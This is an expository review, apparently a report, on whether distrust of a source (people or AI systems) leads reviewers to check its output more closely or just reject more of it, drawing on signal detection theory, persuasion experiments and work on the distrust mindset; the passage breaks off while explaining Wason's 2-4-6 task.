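# How distrust of an information source changes the checking of its output

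## What is distrust of a source, and how is checking told apart from rejection?

Distrust of an information source is a negative expectation about its honesty, competence or reliability. Psychologists have studied how it affects judgement since at least the 1980s, in experiments on persuasion, lie detection and false news, and more recently with text and code from AI systems. The newer work has a practical motive. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) notes that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. An overseer who distrusts a system might inspect its output more carefully, or might just reject more of it.

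Suppose a reviewer at a public agency has to approve a report before publication, and her manager tells her that an AI system she distrusts wrote the draft. She can examine the report more closely than usual by rereading the argument, redoing the arithmetic and looking up the cited figures. She can also believe it less without examining it, and send back claims that she would have passed had a colleague written them. Or she can ignore the fact that an AI wrote it and review as she always does. Closer examination and lower belief are easy to confuse from the outside because both lead her to reject more, but they affect the quality of her decisions in quite different ways.

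### Distrust, suspicion and the source's motives

The standard definitions of distrust come from research on dealings between people. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues discuss two of them in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025). Lewicki and colleagues (1998), writing about organisations, defined distrust as confident negative expectations about another's conduct, including a tendency to attribute sinister intentions. Schul and colleagues (2008) described it as a state in which people feel unable to take what others say or do at face value, usually because they see a conflict of interest. Paaßen and colleagues doubt that the part about intentions applies well to AI, because people typically have reason to distrust an AI system when there is no bad intention. A definition that covers both a lying witness and an error-prone chatbot therefore has to include distrust that assumes no motive.

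Paaßen and colleagues also favour treating trust and distrust as two dimensions that can coexist, rather than as opposite ends of one scale. The reviewer, for example, may trust the system to produce clean grammar but distrust every citation it supplies.

Suspicion differs from distrust, though people often use the words interchangeably. Sinaceur (2010), in *Suspending judgment to create value*, defined suspicion as ambiguity about another's motives, whereas distrust involves a negative expectation about them. In his experiments, suspicious people considered more possible motives and were more willing to seek information than either trusting or distrusting people. In face-to-face negotiations, pairs with one suspicious and one trusting negotiator reached better joint outcomes than pairs in which both were trusting or both were suspicious. In a further experiment, he traced the advantage over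 trusting pairs to the suspicious negotiator's ability to seek information.

The reasoning behind this is plausible: someone who is unsure has more to find out than someone who already expects the worst. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) describes the contrast in terms of goals, with suspicion affecting how people look for information and distrust affecting their need to deal with a possible threat. It adds that most studies of lie detection concern suspicion, and only a few have dealt with distrust proper. Their results may therefore not apply to someone who has already decided that a source is untrustworthy. Findings about negotiators, who can ask each other questions, also may not apply to someone reading a document.

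### Dishonest or merely incompetent

A reader can distrust a source because she thinks it would mislead her or gets things wrong. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes a 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues as one of the two most influential models of trust in psychology. The model separates ability (competence in a given domain) from integrity (keeping to principles the other party accepts) and benevolence (goodwill). Questionnaires can measure these qualities separately. For example, the questionnaire in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an AI assistant built into Reddit, has one item on whether the assistant is honest and another on whether it has the expertise for the task.

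Where a sensible person checks for errors should depend on whether they suspect the source of dishonesty or incompetence. A dishonest source's false claims will tend to cluster where they serve its interests, and fluent, consistent prose is no reassurance. If the source is incompetent, errors will cluster where the work is hard, regardless of who benefits.

With AI, people complain mostly about competence. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, used language models to classify 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI from late 2022 to mid-2025. About 63,600 of the posts expressed distrust, alone or mixed with trust. The models labelled 56,257 posts as expressing distrust over unreliability, 42,312 over incompetence, 17,631 over dishonesty and 10,303 over malevolence; a single post could fall under several categories. The exact ratio is uncertain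 because the models recognised incompetence far better than dishonesty, and a further category, deception, combined lying with hallucination (plausible but false output). The gap is still wide, so experiments on liars and self-interested speakers may be an imperfect guide to how people treat a chatbot.

### Scrutiny, verification and reliance

Scrutiny means putting effort into examining the content itself rather than judging it by who produced it. Verification goes further and tests a claim against something outside it, such as another source, a calculation or a test run. The reviewer scrutinises a paragraph when she asks whether its conclusion follows from its figures, and verifies it when she opens the statistical table the figures supposedly came from. The distinction matters because a fabricated figure can survive any amount of scrutiny if it is plausible and consistent with its surroundings.

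Reliance means acting on a source's output, whatever one thinks of the source. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. For example, a reviewer who distrusts the system may well sign off on the report if the deadline is forty minutes away.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) also distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification and reliance in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, their review of studies of chatbots and other AI advisers. Within verification, they separate attempting a check from catching the error, since a check can miss it. Users may doubt an answer and rely on it anyway, or reject it without verifying anything. Almost every study in the review measured reliance, but far fewer measured scepticism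 or verification, even where the experimenters' whole aim was to provoke them. This is a real weakness in the evidence, because a warning could lower reliance either by making people check or by making them believe everything a bit less. The second effect is blanket scepticism, which lowers belief in everything a source says, whether true or false. Distinguishing it from checking requires measuring how people respond to sound items as well as flawed ones.

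### Why a higher catch rate proves little

Suppose a study finds that reviewers who distrust a source catch 70% of its errors and other reviewers catch 50%. The first group may have checked better, or it may only have rejected more claims. A reviewer who rejected every claim without reading any would catch 100% of the errors.

Gawronski, Nahon and Ng build their approach on this problem in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*. People can accept or reject true information, and they can accept or reject false information. Someone who accepts a lot of falsehoods may be unable to tell them from truths, and so also reject a lot of truths. Or she may accept nearly everything, including the truths. Counting accepted falsehoods does not distinguish these cases. Signal detection theory does, using a method from the study of perception that separates how well people discriminate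 between two kinds of thing from how inclined they are to give one answer.

Applied to the reviewer, the theory supposes that each claim gives her some impression of how faulty it looks. Flawed claims look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, since some sound claims look odd and some flawed ones look fine. She has a cut-off, and rejects whatever looks worse than that. Rejecting a flawed claim is a hit. Rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of flawed claims that she rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims that she rejects. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulae for the two standard measures:

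d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into the point on the bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Similarly, z(0.20) is −0.84, which is below the middle, and z(0.70) is 0.52, which is above it.

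The first measure, d' (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the average flawed claim and the average sound claim as they appear to the reviewer. It measures discernment. At 0 she cannot tell flawed claims from sound ones, and higher values mean she separates them better. The second, c, is the criterion, which is the position of her cut-off relative to the neutral midpoint between the two averages. She leans towards rejecting claims when c is negative and towards accepting them when it is positive.

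The sign of c depends on what a study counts as a hit, which can confuse readers comparing papers. In this report, a hit is the rejection of something flawed. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, a positive c means a tendency to reject.

### A worked example

Suppose the report contains 100 claims, 50 flawed and 50 sound (all numbers in this example are invented). Before the reviewer learns who wrote it, she rejects 25 of the flawed claims and 10 of the sound ones. Her hit rate is 50% and her false-alarm rate is 20%, so d' is 0 − (−0.84), or 0.84. She judges 25 flawed and 40 sound claims correctly, so her accuracy is 65%.

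Now her manager tells her about the AI system. If she responds with blanket scepticism, she lowers her cut-off and examines nothing more closely. If her hit rate then rises to 70% while d' stays at 0.84, her false-alarm rate must rise to about 38%. She catches ten more flawed claims but rejects about nine more sound ones, and her accuracy is 66%. If she checks more closely instead, and the checking works, she might reach the same 70% hit rate while still rejecting only 20% of the sound claims. That gives a d' of 1.37 and an accuracy of 75%.

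| Reviewer's response | Flawed claims rejected | Sound claims rejected | d' | c | Accuracy, 50 flawed in 100 | Accuracy, 10 flawed in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews as before | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 65% | 77% |
| Blanket scepticism | 70% | about 38% | 0.84 | −0.10 | 66% | 63% |
| Closer checking | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 | 75% | 79% |

If a study recorded only caught errors, the last two rows would look equally successful. With half the claims flawed and d' at 0.84, 66% is about the best the sceptical reviewer can do with any cut-off. To improve further, she has to get better at telling good claims from bad ones.

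The last column shows the results for a report in which only 10 claims in 100 are flawed. The hit and false-alarm rates are the same as before, but there are now 90 sound claims that could be wrongly rejected. With blanket scepticism, the reviewer catches 7 flawed claims instead of 5 but wrongly rejects 34 sound ones instead of 18, so her accuracy falls from 77% to 63%. Closer checking instead raises it to 79%. With these rates, blanket scepticism improves on her original approach only if nearly half of what the source produces is flawed, or if missing an error is much worse than wrongly rejecting a sound claim (about eight times worse when 10 claims in 100 are flawed). *Beyond AI advice* applies the same logic in its model, where it is better to lean towards accepting advice when the AI is more accurate than the person.

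Accuracy can also mislead when errors are rare. A reviewer who accepted all 100 claims in the second report would score 90%, higher than any row in the table, without catching a single error. Stanislaw and Todorov list both the proportion of correct answers and the raw hit rate among the measures that mix discernment with bias.

The value of c falls from 0.42 to 0.16 under closer checking, although the reviewer is no harsher on sound claims. It falls because flawed claims now look worse to her, which moves the midpoint between sound and flawed claims while her cut-off stays the same. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) warns more generally that a change in measured bias need not mean that people moved their cut-off.

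The formulae assume that impressions of flawed and sound claims both follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal width particularly doubtful. If it is wrong, d' will change with the cut-off even when discernment stays the same. The assumption can be tested with graded ratings but not with accept-or-reject answers, so a small difference in d' from a study that collected only accept-or-reject answers is weaker evidence than it appears.

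### Shifts of criterion in real judgements

These patterns also occur outside invented reports. Gawronski and colleagues describe a study in which American partisans saw true and false political information. Participants were good at telling true items from false ones when asked whether each item was true. When asked whether they would share it, they became much more reluctant to accept any item, and their ability to tell true from false fell to about chance.

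The study also found that people demanded less of information that suited their own side, which the researchers call myside bias. The difference in threshold between congenial and uncongenial items is thus a third quantity, alongside discernment and overall threshold. Distrust of AI could well work the same way, with readers holding a text to a stricter standard when they believe a machine wrote it. To detect this, an experimenter has to present both sound and flawed texts under each label, AI-written and human-written.

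Gawronski and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers first test whether an intervention against misinformation reduces acceptance of false information, and then whether it does so through discernment, threshold or myside bias. They consider a stricter threshold the right remedy when people are good at telling true from false but accept too much. At a minimum, they say, an intervention should never lower discernment. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that two existing interventions, both online games about fake news, raised the threshold without improving discernment.

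*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that people working with AI can shift their decision criterion while their accuracy stays steady. In the experiment, 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, but the groups that saw recommendations declared a theme present on less evidence than people working alone. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation used roughly the same threshold as people working alone. Participants with more knowledge of the task discriminated better but showed the same shift.

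### Time, gaze and self-report

Because d' and c describe decisions, they don't directly measure what a person did before deciding. A reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge might scrutinise a report at length and still get no better at judging it. Researchers who want to observe scrutiny itself usually measure time or eye movements, or ask people how they checked.

Time is the crudest of these measures, because a long pause can reflect careful thought, confusion or rereading. Benk and Miller's participants took an average of 48.5 seconds per judgement when they explored the evidence for themselves and 28.9 seconds when they had only a recommendation, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

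Eye tracking records fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) uses total fixation time to measure how long a programmer spends on a piece of code, and treats short saccades as a sign of close, line-by-line reading. Programmers in the experiment fixated longer on code that carried an AI label, but their saccades did not get shorter, even though many of them said in interviews that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers did not score how many of the planted faults the programmers found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

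People can look directly at an error without noticing it. The review article *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The experimenters had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking confirmed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible and unexpected while attending to another task. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, caution that most medical studies of the effect cannot rule out other explanations for the misses. The experiment also differs from checking a distrusted report, because a reader who distrusts a report already expects errors. But she may expect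 the wrong kind, such as clumsy phrasing when the error is in a date.

A record of what people did is the better evidence of verification. Blanchard and colleagues suggest tracking whether users consult sources, revise answers or return to the model's output, and consider satisfaction and stated confidence poor substitutes. A log of opened sources shows that someone tried to check. To learn whether the check worked, researchers also need to know which claims were flawed and include enough sound ones to count false alarms.

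## Do people read an argument more closely when its source may be dishonest?

Early experiments on persuasion tested how much a source's reputation changes what people believe. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on disputed topics, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Each article had the same wording whether it was attributed to a source that most students trusted or to one that few did. For the submarine article, the two sources were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy beforehand, and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had.

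The students gave their opinions five days before reading and again immediately afterwards. Among the 61 who attended every session, opinions moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. They learned the facts about equally well, answering 84.0% of quiz questions correctly for trusted sources and 81.5% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss concluded that distrust had interfered with acceptance but not with learning. If so, the students read both kinds of article in the same way.

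The experiment is weaker evidence about reading than about belief. The source's name appeared at the end of each article, so many students may have learned who wrote it only after reading it. A quiz on facts also measures memory, and a reader can remember every fact in an article without asking whether the facts support its conclusion. Among students who already agreed with an article, however, 72% thought its facts justified its conclusion when it came from a trusted source, against 51% when it came from a distrusted one. But the experiment had no deliberately weak articles for comparison, so the students who judged an article more harshly may have examined its argument more closely or may just have marked it down because of its source. The experiment also had no neutral source, and Hovland and Weiss acknowledged that without one they could not tell how much trusted sources had added to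 persuasion and how much distrusted ones had subtracted from it.

Four weeks later the difference in opinion had disappeared. Net agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. Psychologists call this rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that readers still remembered the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with the source. If so, disbelieving a claim only because of its source is a poor long-term safeguard, because readers may later recall the claim without thinking of its source.

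### Two routes to an opinion

Later theorists paid more attention to how people reach an opinion. Chaiken (1980) contrasted a systematic view of persuasion, in which people evaluate the arguments, with a heuristic view, in which they agree or disagree mainly because of cues such as the communicator's credibility. Her distinction became the heuristic-systematic model. Petty and Cacioppo similarly distinguished a central route from a peripheral one in their elaboration likelihood model, where "elaboration" means effortful thinking about the issue.

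An advertising experiment shows the pattern that both models are meant to explain. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments for a product, endorsed by sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The quality of the arguments had more influence on students who were highly involved with the product, while the endorser had more influence on the other students.

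Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, describe the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model before criticising both. In each model, people think hard only if they are able and motivated to, and they usually want their opinions to be accurate. The models differ over how careful thinking combines with reliance on cues. In the elaboration likelihood model, cues have less direct influence the more people think. The heuristic-systematic model allows both kinds of processing to operate at full strength together, and they can reinforce each other or conflict.

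Neither model makes a simple prediction about distrust. In the elaboration likelihood model, the same trait of a source can affect readers differently, depending on how much they are already thinking. A reader who is hardly thinking may reject the text without examining it, just because the source seems dishonest. If a reader is unsure whether the text deserves attention, distrust may determine how much she gives it. If she is already thinking hard, distrust may bias her thoughts about the text. Distrust leads to closer reading only in the second case.

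The argument that distrust makes people read more closely assumes that they want to be right. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, trace the idea to work on how people explain a speaker's position. If a politician praises environmental protection to an audience of environmentalists, listeners cannot tell whether he believes it or wants their votes. If he says the same to factory owners, he risks losing votes, so they infer that he means it. Accepting what an apparently honest source says is thus an easy way to reach a correct opinion, but when the source may be lying, people have to assess the arguments themselves.

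Rejecting a dishonest source's claim also takes little effort, but it is a less reliable shortcut than accepting an honest source's claim. Dishonest people say many true things, so a reader learns less about whether a claim is true from knowing that the speaker is dishonest than from knowing that he is honest. A reader who wants the right answer therefore still has to examine the claim, though one who only wants to avoid being fooled can reject it.

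### Measuring scrutiny with strong and weak arguments

Experimenters test how closely people read a message by writing two versions that recommend the same thing, one with strong arguments and one with weak ones. They then measure how far people's attitudes depend on which version they read. Careful readers should favour the recommendation much more after reading the strong version, while people who barely take in the arguments should respond to both versions in about the same way.

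Petty and colleagues used this test with an article proposing that some students get free tuition in return for work at their university. One strong argument was that the savings would help recruit outstanding professors and Nobel prize winners. The parallel weak argument was that the university could spend them on paint, mowing machinery and shrubbery. The researchers knew the arguments differed in strength because earlier participants, told to think about them, had mainly favourable thoughts about the strong set and unfavourable thoughts about the weak one.

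Comparing strong and weak versions of an argument separates scrutiny from mere disbelief, much as d' and c separate discernment from a strict criterion. If distrust only makes readers believe a source less, both versions should become less persuasive by a similar amount. If it makes them read more closely, the gap in persuasiveness between the versions should widen. Kruglanski and Thompson recount an experiment that supports this interpretation. Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) found that distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong arguments less so, as one would expect if distraction keeps people from noticing the difference.

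A wide gap is still indirect evidence of close reading. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin (2004) suggest that readers may infer a source's expertise from the quality of its arguments. A reader might agree with an article because it sounds competent and she concludes that its author is an expert. Her attitude would then depend on argument quality even though she had not reasoned much about the proposal.

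### Honest sources and readers who dislike effort

*Source Attributions and Persuasion* (Priester and Petty, 1995) provides the most direct evidence that distrust increases scrutiny. In a preliminary study, people associated honesty more closely than any other trait with giving accurate information. Three experiments then varied how honest the source seemed. Some participants read about the source's past honesty, while others saw the source take an expected or unexpected position.

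In all three experiments, the effect of the source's perceived honesty depended on need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Participants low in the trait scrutinised the message less when they believed the source was honest. Among participants high in the trait, who were going to think about the message anyway, perceived honesty had no detectable effect on scrutiny.

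Priester and Petty describe the result as people forgoing scrutiny when a source seems truthful, which attributes the change to trust. This matters in practice because, if trust makes people lazy, removing unwarranted trust should be enough to restore ordinary care, and stronger distrust may produce no further gain. But comparing more honest with less honest sources cannot show whether trust makes people lazy or distrust makes them unusually careful.

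In advertising experiments published in 2003, Priester and Petty found a similar effect with product endorsers. People thought more about the product information when they distrusted the endorser, and they formed stronger attitudes as a result. The trusted and distrusted endorsers both had high expertise, so the experiments concern a source that knows the subject but may not be telling the truth, a situation that favours scrutiny.

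### Surprise without distrust

Surprise about a source can also prompt closer reading. Petty and colleagues noticed that in earlier work on unexpected positions, the speaker had always argued against his own interest, which made him seem honest as well as surprising. To separate surprise from apparent honesty, they used a speaker who argued against his group's interest.

In the first experiment, 66 students read the opening of a letter about who should receive a scholarship and rated the writer's trustworthiness from −3 to 3. A writer who recommended another finalist scored 1.86, and one who recommended himself scored 0.83. When the scholarship was for a whole group, students were more surprised if the writer favoured a group other than his own, but they did not trust him more.

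In the second experiment, 288 students read the tuition article. Its author was either a Black student whose parents had not attended the university or a white student whose parents had. He proposed the scheme for either racial minorities or the children of former students, so it was either for his own group or for the other one. The table gives the readers' average attitudes to the proposal on a scale from 1 to 9.

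| Readers | Whom the author favoured | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | His own group (expected) | 5.04 | 4.83 | 0.21 |
| All | The other group (unexpected) | 5.94 | 4.65 | 1.29 |
| Low need for cognition | His own group | 5.00 | 5.35 | −0.35 |
| Low need for cognition | The other group | 6.07 | 4.45 | 1.62 |
| High need for cognition | His own group | 5.08 | 4.32 | 0.76 |
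| High need for cognition | The other group | 5.80 | 4.84 | 0.96 |

Readers low in need for cognition distinguished strong arguments from weak ones only when the author's position surprised them. Readers high in it did so whether or not they were surprised. The honesty experiments produced the same pattern, but distrust can hardly explain it here. When Petty and colleagues tried similar materials on 48 other students, the surprising and unsurprising authors had almost identical trustworthiness scores, 1.42 and 1.38. The unsurprising authors argued for their own group and had an obvious stake in the matter, but students trusted them well enough, and readers low in need for cognition did not pick out their weak arguments.

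Priester and Petty's third experiment suggests that surprise does not explain the earlier findings on dishonesty. When the source took an unexpected position, readers thought it more honest and scrutinised the message less. If surprise encouraged them to read closely, their trust in the source had a stronger effect. Petty and colleagues did not measure surprise and scrutiny in the same participants, so their claim that surprise explains their own result remains partly an inference.

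### Dishonest experts and incompetent ones

The argument from accuracy should apply to incompetence as well as dishonesty, since neither kind of source can be relied on to be accurate. In experiments, though, people often scrutinise a source's arguments more when they think the source is competent. Tobin and Raymundo (2009), in *Persuasion by Causal Arguments*, gave readers causal arguments from a specialist who was either good or less good at understanding causes specifically. Readers given the more capable source processed the arguments carefully and were more persuaded by strong ones than by weak ones. A plausible reason is that arguments from someone who understands a subject seem worth the effort.

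Clark, Wegener and colleagues (2012), in *Source Expertise and Persuasion*, found that the effect of a source on scrutiny also depends on whether the reader likes the conclusion. Readers scrutinised a message they disagreed with more closely if an expert had written it, and one they agreed with more closely if a non-expert had. Clark and colleagues traced this to readers' expectations. Readers paid more attention when they expected an expert to argue well against their view or a non-expert to argue badly for it.

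Distrust may not make people read more closely when an inexpert source delivers an unwelcome message. Readers have little reason to expect a serious challenge from such a source, and they can dismiss the message without much thought. If they are wrong about the issue and the source is right, they are unlikely to find out. Distrust of a source's competence may therefore lead people to check claims they would like to believe but dismiss the ones they dislike. The same could happen with generative AI, since people complain mostly about its competence.

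A source can also be good in one respect and bad in another. In *Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion*, Ziegler and colleagues (2002) varied a source's expertise together with its likability in one experiment and its honesty in another. Readers scrutinised the message more when the two traits made an unexpected combination, such as expertise with a reputation for dishonesty. This helps explain why expert but untrustworthy endorsers were effective at prompting thought in advertising. It also suggests that scrutiny may fall again when a source comes to seem both ignorant and dishonest, because that combination is more familiar.

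### Careful readers can still be biased

A source's reputation can affect how people judge its arguments even when they are already reading closely. According to the bias hypothesis of the heuristic-systematic model, people may judge an argument more favourably because they believe an expert made it. A close reader who distrusts the source could presumably put their effort into thinking of objections, including poor ones.

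In 2007, Tormala, Briñol and Petty studied people who were thinking carefully about a message. The source's credibility influenced how favourable participants' thoughts were if they learned about the source before the message, and how confident they were in thoughts they had already formed if they learned about it afterwards. Neither effect is an increase in scrutiny, since the participants were already thinking hard.

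The second effect suggests another explanation for the Yale results. Students who found *Pravda*'s name at the end of an article may have understood the argument but then lost confidence in their favourable reaction to it. In experiments on distrust generally, it matters whether people learn the source before or after they read. Knowing it beforehand can change how they read the text, but if they learn it afterwards and don't reread, it mostly changes what they think of the text.

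### The average effect of credibility

On average, people believe distrusted sources less, though the effect is modest. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, combined 53 experimental samples totalling 4,502 participants. Credible sources were more persuasive than non-credible ones by 0.35 standard deviations straight after the message, and by 0.21 at a later test, about two weeks afterwards on average. A second statistical model, which allows for real differences between studies, gave 0.42 and 0.23. These averages may not hold for research on credibility as a whole, because the analysis covered only experiments that measured attitudes at least twice after the message, and many of those were about the sleeper effect.

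The effect was largest, at 0.75, among people with no prior attitude on the topic and little knowledge of it. It was 0.46 among those with no prior attitude but more knowledge. Among people who already had an attitude, it was 0.33 for those with less knowledge and 0.24 for those with more, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kumkale and colleagues see this as a limit on the two-route models, which predict that less able or less motivated readers will rely on the source whether or not they already have an opinion. The results are also somewhat reassuring about specialists, whose judgements on familiar topics should depend less on who is speaking.

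The value fell from 0.75 to 0.35 by the later test. In both models, attitudes based on careful thought tend to last longer than those based on shortcuts, so the rapid decline suggests that these readers had relied on the source instead of the arguments.

None of this contradicts the experiments on scrutiny, because average agreement does not show how closely people read. Suppose that distrust made readers rate strong arguments half a point higher and weak arguments half a point lower. The average would not change, even though readers were distinguishing more sharply between strong and weak arguments. The meta-analysis shows that distrust lowers belief overall. The experiments with strong and weak arguments show that it also makes some readers respond more strongly to content, and both effects can occur in the same person.

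### Are there really two routes?

Kruglanski and Thompson reject the division, on which most of this research rests, between thinking about an argument and relying on its source. They hold that an argument and its source's reputation are both evidence, and that people reason from them in the same way. When a scientist says that freon destroys the ozone layer and should be banned, one listener may agree because he believes that anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned. Another may agree because he believes that experts are usually right and knows that she is an expert. Psychologists had called the first listener systematic and the second superficial, but in Kruglanski and Thompson's account both apply a general rule to a particular fact.

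On one view, information takes effort to process when it is complex, whether it concerns the source or the argument. Evidence about a source can be longer and more complicated than an argument. On this view, experiments that give people a page of arguments and one line about the author don't show that people think about arguments but merely react to sources. A reader who studies a source's past errors in detail is working hard, even if she never examines the source's current claim.

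This is a good objection to the theory, and Kruglanski and Thompson admit that they had a large body of apparently contrary findings to explain. It weakens the results on dishonesty less, because people low in need for cognition still distinguished strong from weak arguments better when they doubted the source's honesty, whatever mental process was responsible. But the objection does remove the assumption that relying on a source is the worse method. If a source has been right 99 times in 100 and the reader knows little about the subject, her own judgment of the arguments may well be less reliable than the source's word.

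### When distrust leads to closer reading

These experiments suggest that doubt about a source's honesty increases scrutiny mainly in people who are able to read carefully but otherwise wouldn't. The effect is probably strongest when the source still seems to know the subject. Doubt about competence increases scrutiny less reliably, because readers may decide that the text is not worth their time, especially if they dislike its conclusion. Most of the participants were students reading a short message that the experimenter had given them, so the experiments provide little evidence about someone with a long report and a deadline, who could respond to distrust by not reading the report at all.

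These experiments also do not establish that closer readers reached more accurate conclusions. An attitude to free tuition has no correct score, and a weak argument can be true, as the claim that the savings would pay for shrubbery may well be. Experimenters choose strong arguments because people who think about them respond favourably, and an invented statistic could easily pass that test. A distrustful reader who examined the text closely, without looking anything up, might find the false claim more convincing than someone who only skimmed it would.

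## Does distrust change how people reason?

Logic problems and tables of figures have correct answers, so researchers can use them to test whether distrust makes people more accurate as well as more attentive. There are two main accounts of how it might. In one, a person who distrusts a source scrutinizes the specific claim she suspects. In the other, distrust puts her in a frame of mind in which she thinks of alternatives to whatever she is considering, including her own ideas.

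Suppose a contractor lies to a reviewer, and later that day she checks a report by a colleague she trusts. She will read the report as she always does if distrust only makes her check suspect claims more closely. But if distrust changes how she thinks in general, she may also test the colleague's conclusions harder, and perhaps her own first impressions of them.

### Epistemic vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that people have mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed by others. People depend on each other for much of what they know, but other people make mistakes and sometimes gain by misleading their listeners. Without some way to limit that risk, listening to others would no longer be worthwhile.

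Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another but still watch where others are going, and pay more attention when someone looks aggressive or absent-minded.

"Epistemic Vigilance" (Sperber et al., 2010) distinguishes vigilance towards a source from vigilance towards content. The first concerns whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and the second whether the claim fits what the listener already believes. If a claim conflicts with the listener's beliefs, her response depends on who made it. She will probably accept a man's word about his own age even if she had guessed differently. If a drunk in the street tells her that there is a white elephant around the corner, she can dismiss the claim at once. When she is confident of both the source and her own belief, she has to work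 out which is wrong.

The theory does not imply that distrust always makes people reason harder, since the listener rejects the drunk's claim without scrutiny. In *Beware of vested interests*, Gierth and Bromme (2020) drew a narrower prediction from it, that people would look for evidence against a claim when the speaker seems willing to deceive them and the claim serves the speaker's interests.

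Experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues suggested that people automatically accept what they hear and evaluate it only afterwards. Participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw whether each was true or false. Those who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care about Monishnas. Hasson and colleagues later used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. If Sperber and colleagues are right, people may make little effort to check claims that seem unimportant to them, whoever the source is.

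### The distrust mindset

The idea that distrust changes how people think in general comes from work by Yaacov Schul, Ruth Mayo and Eugene Burnstein. In *Encoding under Trust and Distrust* (2004), they reported three experiments on the associations that come to mind when people read a word. Participants saw a word together with a signal of trust or distrust, and the experimenters measured how quickly participants recognised a second word. Reading a word normally helps people recognise others with a similar meaning, so they recognise "transitory" faster after reading "temporary". With a signal of distrust, participants recognised "transitory" faster after "permanent" than after "temporary".

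Schul, Mayo and Burnstein concluded that people who feel distrust automatically consider what would follow if the information were false. The effect occurred even when participants' distrust had no meaningful connection with the word they read and they had no chance to prepare a response. But the experiments only show which ideas came to mind, and a person can think of "light" on reading "dark" without checking whether the room is dark.

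*The value of distrust* (2008), by the same researchers, argued that distrust should help people when the obvious assumption is wrong and hinder them when it is right. For example, a buyer would usually take a car's shiny paint as a sign that the car runs well, but a buyer who distrusts the seller may suspect that the paint hides a fault. In three experiments, participants predicted events from several cues or solved arithmetic puzzles made of matchsticks. Distrust made them more sensitive to unexpected relationships, such as an outcome that rises with one cue and falls with another.

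Mayo (2015), in *Cognition is a matter of trust*, called this way of thinking a distrust mindset. She proposed that an untrustworthy source, an unrelated cue or a person's own distrustful character can evoke it.

### Testing a guess with a counter-case

In 1960, Peter Wason devised a puzzle that shows whether people look for evidence against their own ideas. The experimenter presents the series 2-4-6 and asks what rule it follows. Most people guess that each number is 2 more than the last. They test this guess by proposing other series, and the experimenter tells them whether each one follows the rule.

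Someone who guesses that the numbers must go up by 2 will usually propose a series that fits the guess, such as 8-10-12. Psychologists call this a positive test. The experimenter says yes, which seems to confirm the guess. But the true rule is any series of increasing numbers, so every series that goes up by 2 gets a yes, and positive tests can never expose the mistake. A negative test is a series that breaks the guessed rule, such as 8-10-18. The person expects a no, but the experimenter says yes, so the person learns that the guess is wrong.

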